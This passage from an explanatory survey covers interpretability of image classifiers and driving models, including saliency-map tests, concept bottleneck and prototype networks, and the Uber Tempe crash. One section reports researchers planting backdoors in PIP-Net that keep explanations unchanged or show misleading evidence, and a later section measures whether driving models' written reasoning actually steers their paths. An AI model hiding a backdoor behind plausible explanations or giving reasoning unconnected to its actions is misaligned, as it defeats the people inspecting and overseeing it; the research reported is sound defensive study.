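The finding about the horse tag holds despite this criticism, because erasing and pasting the tag changed the classifier's answer, and that result doesn't depend on the maps. Without such an experiment, an unfaithful map can be worse than none. If a hospital inspects an X-ray model using guided backpropagation, the map may outline the ribs and lungs just as clearly as it would for a network with random weights. Staff reassured by the map may then skip testing the model on patients from outside the hospital, which would have revealed its dependence on markers.

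Other researchers have questioned the tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the pictures used. If a picture has one main object, even a random network may produce a map of it, since there is little else to highlight. The paper used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these pictures because it highlighted the correct object and its maps differed from those of a random network. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) also criticises tests that randomise a network from the output backwards.

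These objections weaken the case against guided backpropagation in particular, but they don't show that its maps are faithful on ordinary photographs. The original tests are still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, applies one of them to a new design. Such tests work best as a minimum requirement, because a map can change when the model's weights change and still be wrong about what the model uses.

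### Shortcuts the inspector does not suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal shortcuts to someone who does not already know what to look for. They planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. The shortcuts were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each appeared only in pictures of a single class, such as hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

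They called a model faulty if adding the shortcut to other pictures made it choose that class more than 85% of the time, and clean if this happened less than 10% of the time. They then compared four kinds of attribution map, including plain gradients and guided backpropagation but not relevance propagation. The scores below measure how similar two maps look. The researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

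| Comparison, with the hospital tag as the shortcut | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of a tagged picture, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Clean model's map of a tagged picture, and a map of the tag alone | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Faulty and clean models' maps of an untagged picture | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

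The maps highlighted the tag when a model relied on it (first row), but also when the model did not (second row). For plain gradients on dogs, the clean model's maps matched the tag slightly better than the faulty model's, at 0.76 and 0.71 respectively. An inspector who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned almost nothing about which model was faulty. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background.

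*Feature salience* (2026) offers a possible reason for such false alarms. It argues from experiments with watermarks and image lightness that explanations mainly reflect whatever is prominent in a picture, whether or not it helps with the task.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the third row that maps of ordinary pictures would not alert an inspector to a hidden shortcut. The scores support this less clearly than the paper suggests, because all except those for guided backpropagation are between 0.32 and 0.42, which means the faulty and clean models' maps did look different. But an inspector would need a clean model to see the difference, and anyone who had one could use it instead of the faulty model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown shortcuts and proposes a score for comparing different kinds of explanation.

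The 2022 study also included 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| What people saw | Clean, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Clean, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
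| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A concept score measures how strongly a class depends on something the user names, such as a hospital tag. The user must first collect example pictures of it. Only people who had both the warning and these scores rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, every kind of explanation lowered the model's rating from 4 to 3. Explanations therefore made people more cautious, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital or company might still release a model with that rating.

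Adebayo and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which maps made by relevance propagation improved people's understanding of an image classifier. But the maps gave people only limited help in predicting the classifier's answers to new pictures, which is what matters for unusual inputs.

This evidence conflicts with the horse case less than it first appears to. About a fifth of the horse photographs were tagged, so an inspector who looked at enough maps would eventually see the tag highlighted, and the grouping software made this more likely. But if no available picture contains the shortcut, the maps provide very little evidence of it.

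### Pretrained models and automated searches

Most image classifiers now start from a network pretrained on a large image collection, as the one in the aeroplane case did. This may help when that collection lacks the shortcut, but it does not guarantee that the classifier will avoid it. DeGrave and colleagues also started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and so did the models that could detect COVID-19 with the lungs hidden. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that networks tend to rely on simple cues, such as watermarks and background textures, when these predict the label as well as more complicated ones do.

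The pretrained network may also contain shortcuts. A 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, cited in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), used explanations to reveal Clever Hans effects in models trained without labels. Developers often build many products on one such model, so a single shortcut could affect all of them.

Planted shortcuts show how much such a cue can inflate a score. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs only to speech recordings in which the speaker sounded happy. The model's AUC for recognising happy speech rose from 0.761 to 0.943. A developer who did not know about the coughs would probably have mistaken the higher score for a real improvement.

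Some automated searches examine the data instead of the model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses detector models that each respond to one kind of shortcut. If a detector can separate positive X-rays from negative ones better than chance, the data contain that shortcut. The detectors found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes free software that checks large collections before training and suggests images for people to review. These searches can find differences, such as contrast, that would hardly show on a map, but a clean result covers only the kinds of shortcut the software was built to find.

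A model is easier to repair once somebody has found its shortcut. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) tests a method that removes a watermark from the training pictures and then retrains the model. The retrained model is tested on pictures where the watermark no longer goes with the label, because a model that still used the shortcut could score well on pictures like the original training set. The watermark's exact location is supplied in place of a human overseer's input, so the test measures only the repair, not the search for the shortcut. Retraining can also make a model rely on a different shortcut. If engineers erased the copyright tags from PASCAL VOC, the Fisher vector classifier might rely more heavily on hurdles, so they would need to check its maps and test it on edited pictures again.

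## Bird classifiers built from named parts and example patches

Researchers use attribution maps to explain networks that were not designed to be readable. Some researchers instead change the network so that its answer depends on intermediate results a person can check. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named attributes, such as wing colour, and then predicts the class from only those attributes. A prototype network compares parts of an image with parts of stored training images. In both, only the last steps are readable, because an ordinary deep network still turns the pixels into attributes or descriptions of patches. Researchers have tested both designs mainly on Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species.

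### Predicting attributes before species

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the design as

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}).$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $g$ is a deep network that predicts 112 yes-or-no attributes $\hat{c}$, and $f$ predicts the species $\hat{y}$. In the bird model, $f$ is a single layer of weights. Its only input is the attribute values, so the photograph can affect the predicted species only through them.

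The red-bellied woodpecker has a red crown, striped wings and a pale throat. The red-headed woodpecker also has a red crown, but its throat is red and its wings have no stripes. Suppose the model knows only these two species and three attributes, with the invented weights below, and is given a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker in which a shadow hides the stripes.

| | Weight for red-bellied | Weight for red-headed | Model's reading | After a correction |
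|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red crown | 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Striped wings | 3 | −2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Red throat | −2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score for red-bellied | | | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Score for red-headed | | | 3.1 | 1.3 |

The model predicts "red-headed" with 88% confidence. A birdwatcher who can see the stripes can set that attribute to 1 without knowing the species, and the prediction changes to "red-bellied" with 92% confidence.

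Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. They trained $f$ on the true attributes in the independent version and on the predictions of $g$ in the sequential version. In the joint version, they trained both parts at once to minimise the species error plus $\lambda$ times the attribute error, where $\lambda$ is a constant. A small $\lambda$ lets the model predict the attributes less accurately if that helps it identify more species correctly.

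| Model | Wrong species, original photographs | Wrong species, changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent | 24.0% | 48.2% |

On the original photographs, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by two to seven percentage points. It did not lower accuracy on a second task, grading arthritis in knee X-rays from ten attributes such as bone spurs. On that task, the joint model's typical error was 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.441 for a standard network.

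### Correcting attributes by hand

Koh and colleagues simulated corrections by replacing predicted attributes with the values recorded in the dataset. On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten attributes reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird model also improved substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of attributes, which they chose in random order.

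The independent version improved most when given the correct attribute values, probably because its second part had been trained on true values. A joint knee model with a very small $\lambda$ got slightly worse when given the correct values, because its attributes no longer quite matched their names.

No people took part, and the simulated expert never made a mistake. Because the labels for individual photographs were noisy, Koh and colleagues had given every photograph of a species the same attributes by majority vote. If most crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, then all crows were given that label. Correcting a bird's attributes therefore also told the model about its species, a clue to the answer that a birdwatcher looking at an unusual individual might not have.

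### Birds on new backgrounds

The right-hand column of the table comes from a test on unusual inputs. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new scenes. During training, each species had its own type of scene. Black-billed cuckoos, for example, always appeared on forest paths. For the test, the researchers shuffled the scenes, so the cuckoos appeared in coffee shops instead.

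The standard network had learned to rely on the background scenes and got 62.7% of the birds wrong. The bottleneck models did better because many species share attributes such as black wings, so each attribute appeared against many scenes in training. They still misidentified about half the birds. Koh and colleagues call the test a toy experiment whose result depends on which attributes are used and how the test images differ from the training images.

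It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the bottleneck, because the bottleneck models learned from attribute labels that the standard network never received. Koh and colleagues also trained a network that predicted attributes as a side task but did not have to classify the bird from those predictions alone. It had the lowest error on the original photographs, 16.2%. Their comparison on changed backgrounds does not include this network, so the extra labels alone might explain some of the improvement.

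### Comparing patches with training photographs

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the prototype network ProtoPNet. (Cynthia Rudin, the advocate of readable models, is one of the authors.) The early layers divide a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and describe each patch by a list of numbers. The network also stores ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all. Its similarity score for prototype $j$ is

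$$s_j = \max_{z} \log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\epsilon},$$

where $z$ runs over the patches of the photograph, $p_j$ is the prototype's list of numbers, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If we ignore $\epsilon$, a squared distance of 0.01 gives a score of 4.6, a distance of 1 gives 0.69 and a distance of 10 gives 0.10. The score for a species is a weighted sum of these similarities.

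Training has three stages. The first pulls each photograph's patches towards the prototypes of its own species and pushes them away from those of other species. The second replaces every prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that each prototype has a picture people can look at. The third adjusts the weights.

Chen and colleagues show how the trained network classifies a picture of a red-bellied woodpecker. One prototype of that species matches the bird's head with a similarity of 6.499, and another matches its wing with a similarity of 4.392. If both had a weight of 1, they would add about 10.9 points to the species' score. The network calculates a score for every other species in the same way, and red-bellied woodpecker scores highest. A user can see which patch matched which training picture but has to guess whether the network responded to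 the stripes, the colour or something else.

The design had little effect on accuracy. When Chen and colleagues built it on six standard networks, accuracy rose by 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points on two older ones and fell by between 0.3 and 3.5 points on the other four. Adding up the scores of three prototype networks gave 84.8% accuracy, close to the best opaque models of the time, but left the user with about thirty prototypes per species to inspect. Many of these may show much the same thing. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) find that prototypes tend to be repetitive. They propose choosing more distinct ones by clustering the patch descriptions of large pretrained networks.

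### Recognising unfamiliar images

The similarity formula could help detect unfamiliar images. If no patch is close to any prototype, every similarity is near zero, and so is every species' score. Softmax then gives each of the 200 species a probability of about 0.5%, as in the radial basis function network described earlier. But this works only if the early layers place unfamiliar images far from the prototypes, and they are trained only to tell bird species apart.

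In practice, prototype networks may not recognize when an image is unfamiliar. PIP-Net, a later prototype network, is meant to abstain when an image matches none of its prototypes, and its developers reported good results. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained PIP-Net on skin photographs and bone X-rays, then tested it on pictures of birds. It accepted about 65% of them as familiar and never abstained from a diagnosis. Their setup may have differed from the original in some way that matters, but pictures of birds look very different from bone X-rays.

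Another approach adds a detector to a finished classifier. Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Pattern Identification*, trained four or six pattern detectors, either for a whole dataset or for each class, that look for parts which recur in the training images. Detector $i$ finds its best match $H_i$ anywhere in the image and converts it into a confidence:

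$$C_i(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(H_i(x)-\mu_i)/\sigma_i}}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the typical match among training images and $\sigma_i$ measures the spread. An average training image scores 50%, and an image whose match is $3\sigma_i$ weaker scores about 5%. The software averages the detectors' scores and can show training images with the expected parts, so a user can see what is missing. The average score ranks images by familiarity but is not a calibrated probability, since even a normal image scores only about 50%.

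Xu-Darme and colleagues tested the method on birds, cars and a mixed collection of objects. They used images from other datasets, and also distorted familiar images increasingly strongly to check whether confidence fell steadily. The method performed about as well as existing methods that also need no unfamiliar images for tuning, so its advantage is that its warnings are easier to understand. Every method's results depended on the training data, the kind of unfamiliarity and the design of the classifier.

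A detector can also measure an input's distance to the training examples themselves. Deep k-nearest neighbours, a 2018 method by Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel, finds the training examples closest to an input at each layer of the network. If most of these neighbours have the predicted label, the training data supports the answer. If they have many different labels, the system can treat the answer as doubtful and show the user the neighbours.

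PatchCore, which inspects images for defects, similarly measures how far each patch is from the nearest patch in a store of known-normal images. The weakness is that harmless changes, such as different lighting, also increase the distance. De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026), in *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to split the difference between a patch $z$ and its nearest normal patch $m$ into a few active features:

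$$z - m \approx \sum_k h_k w_k$$

Each $w_k$ is a pattern the autoencoder has learned and $h_k$ is its strength. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, used example images to label each of 64 features as a sign of a defect, a distraction or uncertain. This cost about $3 per object category. The researchers then removed the distractions, strengthened the signs of defects and measured the distance again.

Across 40 categories, the average AUC for telling defective from normal images rose from 0.872 to 0.886. In three other categories, it rose from 0.607 to 0.660 on images with real changes in lighting, position or background. Changing randomly chosen features lowered the average AUC across the 40 categories, which suggests the labels were informative. The gains are modest, and the method needs some examples of defects in advance.

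Disagreement among named concepts is another sign of a possible error. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. Each class has $K$ short descriptions, and the method ranks the descriptions of all classes by how well they fit the image. If the top $K$ all belong to the predicted class, the answer is probably right, while a mixture of classes suggests an error. Higher-ranked descriptions count for more. In a simplified example with three descriptions per species and weights of 3, 2 and 1, a predicted species whose descriptions rank first and third gets four of the six points.

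The paper presents this ranking as a more reliable measure of confidence, and users can also see from it which classes the model may be confusing. The ranking is less clearly suited to an image that belongs to none of the classes, because such an image could happen to fit one class's descriptions consistently.

A concept bottleneck model allows a similar check. Every species in CUB has a fixed list of attributes, so a program could count the predicted attributes that conflict with the predicted species' list and send the photograph to a person if there are too many. This would help only if the model detects the attributes in the picture.

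### A bird classifier that used pictures of cars

Baniecki and Biecek also tested whether the pictures a prototype network displays explain its answers. They used ProtoViT, a more recent prototype network trained on birds. They searched photographs of cars for the patches whose lists of numbers were closest to those of ProtoViT's bird prototypes, replaced the prototypes with these patches, and briefly retrained the network.

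| Size of ProtoViT (parameters) | Accuracy with bird prototypes | Accuracy with car prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| 22 million | 86.1% | 83.6% |
| 12 million, different design | 87.2% | 85.7% |

The network's explanations were now absurd. It identified a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because the bird's eye scored 3.23 out of 4 for similarity to a car headlight. In other cases it matched black wings with black car doors. The calculation was still accurate because it uses the lists of numbers, which the pictures only illustrate. If the prototypes had shown birds, a viewer would probably have found the same kind of match convincing.

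This also weakens similarity as a test for unfamiliar images, since the network evidently represents some car patches much like bird patches. But Baniecki and Biecek chose the closest matches from a collection of car photographs, so an average car might still score low.

In a second experiment, the researchers planted backdoors in PIP-Net. A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes the network's answer when a certain mark appears, here a small patch in the corner of a skin photograph or bone X-ray. In one version, they trained the network to give almost the same explanation with or without the mark. In another, they trained it to display misleading evidence for the wrong answer. Depending on the network and the data, the mark changed between 75% and 97% of predictions, and accuracy on normal images fell by at most about six percentage points. Inspecting all the prototypes would not have revealed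 the backdoor, because none of the pictures used to display them contained the mark.

Both attacks show that a buyer who receives a finished prototype network cannot rely on its displayed reasons as proof that it is sound. The attacks require access to the model and its training, so they do not show that explanations become misleading by accident. Baniecki and Biecek think concept bottleneck models are harder to manipulate in this way, because people have labelled the concepts in advance, but they note that nobody had yet tried backdoors on them.

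### Attributes that carry hidden information

Named attributes have a different weakness, which researchers call leakage. A bottleneck model can use them to carry information that their names do not express. For example, a model might give "striped wings" a value of 0.93 for one woodpecker and 0.97 for another. A user would read both as "yes", but the second part of the model could use the difference to tell the species apart.

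In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the attributes that annotators had recorded for each photograph, without the photograph itself. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds correctly, while common bottleneck models exceed 70%. The human labels are noisy and record only yes or no, so a model using only the named attributes might score above 37.5%, but the gap suggests that much of the bottleneck models' accuracy comes from something else.

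The majority vote is partly responsible. The voted labels agree with the annotators' labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time, because a bird may be facing away or have unusual plumage. A model that predicted only the attributes visible in each photograph would therefore score about 82% against the voted labels. The bottleneck model in the audit scored 94.8%, which it could reach only by identifying the species and outputting its typical attributes. Such a model might well label a white crow's wings black. A check for conflicts between the attributes and the predicted species would then find nothing, even when both were wrong.

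Saralajew and colleagues then limited a model to patches of 33 by 33 pixels, so that it could not use the whole bird to predict an attribute. Accuracy at identifying species from the predicted attributes fell from 72% to 43%. The model still found body attributes near the body only 18% of the time, compared with 80% for head attributes near the head, because the head is the best clue to the species. Training on the labels for individual photographs raised the body figure to 46% but lowered the head figure to 59%.

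They also blurred the relevant part of the bird in a concept embedding model, a popular variant that stores a list of numbers for each attribute as well as a score. The attribute's score fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, and someone watching the attributes would have had little sign of why. *Concept Bottleneck Models* had assumed that accurate attributes make hand corrections trustworthy. The audit weakens that assumption, although it did not test corrections directly. According to Saralajew and colleagues, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) had already found that jointly trained models encode information beyond their concepts.

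Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is useful, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model without any leakage would often be too inaccurate to use. He proposes a training objective that encourages harmless leakage while keeping the model accurate and correctable. Saralajew and colleagues agree that developers need not remove all leakage, but want them to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. Checking first seems right for unusual inputs, because a cue to the typical species is least reliable on an atypical bird.

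### The cost of labelling concepts

Concept bottleneck models need labels for every attribute during training, but not once they are in use. CUB has 312 attributes for each of its 11,788 photographs, or almost 3.7 million judgments. Only one paid online worker labelled each photograph, which is why the labels are noisy. Koh and colleagues point out that good concepts can partly offset this work. Their knee model needed only about a quarter of the training X-rays to match a standard network, and a doctor who is already reading an X-ray can add a few labels with fairly little extra effort.

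The list of attributes also limits what the model can report. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) explains that researchers usually drop any attribute found in fewer than ten species, because there are too few examples to learn it from. This leaves 112 of the 312 attributes and removes the rare ones that might distinguish an unusual bird.

Prototype networks avoid this expense because they need only species labels, but their prototypes have no names. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) combines the two designs. Its model matches each part of an image to a stored prototype and takes the named concepts from that prototype, so a user can see the picture each concept came from. The paper suggests that vision-language models, which process both images and text, can supply the concept labels instead of people.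 But separating an image into parts takes additional work. Saralajew and colleagues note that on CUB the model treats the whole photograph as a single part, so its prototypes cannot show whether "striped wings" came from the wings.

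## The 2018 Uber test-car crash in Tempe and readable intermediate outputs

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. In that time the software labelled her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never a pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board could reconstruct this sequence because the car had recorded a label and a predicted path for each object. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes the timeline.

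The software ran in stages. Each stage passed a readable result to the next, even when nobody could follow the calculation that produced it. A concept bottleneck model passes on its attributes in much the same way.

### How the stages worked

Engineers call this a modular design. The perception stage combined data from laser scanning (lidar), radar and cameras to detect objects, and labelled each one a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". The tracking stage linked detections of the same object over time. The prediction stage used this history and a goal based on the object's label to predict its path. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane usually got the goal of continuing along that lane. The planning stage then compared the predicted paths with the car's own route and adjusted its speed and steering.

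The history matters because a single position does not show movement. If an object is now at distance $y_1$ from the car's path and was at distance $y_0$ a time $\Delta t$ earlier, the simplest forecast of its distance after another $h$ seconds is

$$y(h) = y_1 + \frac{y_1 - y_0}{\Delta t}\,h.$$

Suppose a woman is 6 m from the car's path and was 7.4 m away a second ago. She is approaching at 1.4 m per second, so the software predicts that she will be 0.4 m from the path in four seconds, which means a collision. Without the earlier position, the software cannot calculate her speed. If it treats her as stationary, it predicts that she will still be 6 m away, and the car drives on.

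Uber's software discarded an object's history whenever it changed the object's label. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their observed speed that they would cross, but only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

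### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when it detected the woman. It had slowed to 39 mph by the time it hit her, mostly because it was approaching a planned right turn.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | – |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | – |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | – |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | – |
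| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the left lane, alternating | – |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | – |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | – |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

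Each time the software relabeled the woman, it discarded the evidence that she was moving across the road. But even at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, when the label had lasted long enough for the software to use some history, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles there.

The car did not brake hard even when it recognised the emergency. Uber had programmed it to wait one second first, while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when this delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if it could prevent the collision without decelerating at more than 7 m/s² or increasing its deceleration by more than 5 m/s² each second. It would not brake hard just to lessen the impact.

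A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the wrong predictions mattered more than the delay. When the software first labelled the woman a bicycle, the car was about 50 m away and needed about 42 m to stop within those limits, so a correct prediction then would have been just in time. By 1.2 seconds before impact, braking at once under the same limits would have reduced the collision speed only to between 30 and 35 mph.

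### Failures of supervision

Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to handle emergencies. Video from inside the car shows that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and back up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

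The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond in time. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for doing too little about over-reliance on automation. Such over-reliance tends to increase as a system fails less often. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Its supervisors rarely reviewed the cabin videos, although they found 18 operators breaking the company's phone rules in the reviews they did between April 2017 and February 2018.

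The car also came with Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving, partly because the two radar systems might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates the system's performance, but in closed-course tests, a standard car of this model also either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed substantially.

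### What people could have seen before the crash

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how Uber played back the recorded data for the investigators, who examined the sensor output and used it to build the timeline. The timeline let them separate faults that would otherwise have looked like a single failure. The sensors had detected the woman early enough, but the system's label for her kept changing. The prediction rules made this problem worse, and the braking rules removed the last chance to reduce the impact.

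Uber could then repair the stages separately. Its later software keeps an object's history when the label changes, allows for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks, and brakes without the one-second delay even when braking can only soften a collision. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version and reported that the software would have labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber ran this test itself on a crash it had already studied, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual scenes.

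The records show that the label switched between "vehicle" and "other", but not what in the sensor data made the classifier switch. Finding the cause would require looking inside the perception stage.

Uber could have learned much of the rest before the crash. The rule that discarded an object's history was part of the design, so a reviewer could have asked what would happen to a person whose label kept changing. Uber knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. Its training course included such pedestrians, and its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. Test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Uber could have assigned engineers to search recordings of those trips for objects whose labels kept changing and compare each object's predicted path with its real one.

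The labels were no use to the operator during the drive. Her tablet displayed the route and the car's movement. A list of labels would have given her another reason to look away from the road, and she would have learned more by watching the road.

A second program could have used the labels, however, for example by slowing the car whenever an object on the road changed label several times within a second or two, as happened here between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact. This rule would also have slowed the car for many harmless objects, and Uber had introduced the braking delay to avoid such false alarms. Engineers could have used the recorded trips to measure how often they would occur. The readable outputs did not prevent the crash because no person or program was assigned to act on them.

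### Driving networks without readable stages

Since the crash, many developers have moved away from modular designs. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a shift towards end-to-end networks, which turn camera images, route information and the car's recent movements directly into a planned path.

An end-to-end network loses less information between input and output. Uber's planning stage received only a label and a predicted path, so it inherited every mistake in them. An end-to-end network needs no fixed list of labels or hand-written goals. Training can adjust the whole network towards good driving, and it could in principle learn to slow down for something in the road without first determining whether it is a bicycle. Yu and colleagues note promising results on rare and difficult scenes.

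The disadvantage of an end-to-end network is that its internal activity is not expressed in terms such as "pedestrian" or "lane". If an end-to-end car had hit the woman in Tempe, its records might have contained only the camera images and the planned path. Investigators could not have told from these whether the network had missed her or had detected her and misjudged her speed. They could still have rerun the network on edited images, as researchers did when they erased the copyright tag from the horse photographs, but they would have needed many experiments to learn what a modular system's log would have recorded directly.

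Developers now restore some visibility in two ways. One is an auxiliary output, an extra prediction the network makes alongside the path, such as the positions of other road users or a short command like "slow down". The other is written reasoning, in which a vision-language-action model (a network that handles images, text and driving) describes its decision before producing the path. Nvidia's Alpamayo models write one sentence giving a manoeuvre and the reason for it. AutoVLA writes a longer, structured account, and ORION answers a series of questions about the scene.

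Either kind of output can be accurate without influencing the driving. According to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), some designs generate the text and the path from the same visual information, but the path does not explicitly depend on the text. Similarly, a network with an auxiliary display could draw a box around a pedestrian and still plan a path through the box. Long written reasoning is also too slow for driving in real time.

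### Whether the written reasoning matches the path

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this by editing the reasoning of four models and leaving the images unchanged. Any change of wording can shift a network's output slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

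$$\Delta = d_{\text{edit}} - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

Here $d$ is the average distance between the path planned after the change and the original path. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The first two columns below give $\Delta$ as a share of that movement. The last column shows how often a model's unedited path ended on the side (left or right) stated in its reasoning.

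| Model | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten | Path went the stated way |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 scenes |
| ORION | 7% | About 0% | Too few scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0% | 19% | 71 of 155 scenes |

(ORION's figures come from a different collection of scenes. On that collection, AutoVLA went the stated way in 187 of 202.)

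The direction in AutoVLA's text was usually right, but deleting the reasoning moved the path more than rewriting the decision did. The text therefore seems to describe the path but do little to determine it. In Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, rewriting the decision had a larger effect than in any other model, but the stated direction predicted where the path ended no better than chance.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the link between reasoning and driving is often weak, but two features of their method may make it look weaker than it is. First, they compare the effect of editing the reasoning with the effect of blanking the cameras, which is an extreme change. An edit that turns a small move to the left into a small move to the right could matter to a cyclist even if its effect is only a fifth as large. Second, the direction test uses the side on which the path ends. If the reasoning calls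 for a slight move left within the lane on a right-hand bend and the car makes that move, its path still ends to the right, so the test would count a contradiction.

In a second experiment, the researchers digitally removed the object that a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. In its new reasoning, the model never treated the missing object as present, which is good evidence that the text responds to the images. But the new path did not always follow the new reasoning.

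Yu and colleagues took account of the road when they compared sentences with paths, and found better agreement. They collected 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulations built from real drives and judged by hand whether each sentence was grounded in the scene, safe and logical. A third failed, usually because the images did not support a claim in the sentence, such as that a vehicle was ahead when it was in the next lane. Of the sentences about following another vehicle, 40 of 52 were reliable, compared with only 16 of 42 about changing lanes and three of eight about yielding. They chose the scenes for variety, so the rates may not apply to ordinary traffic.

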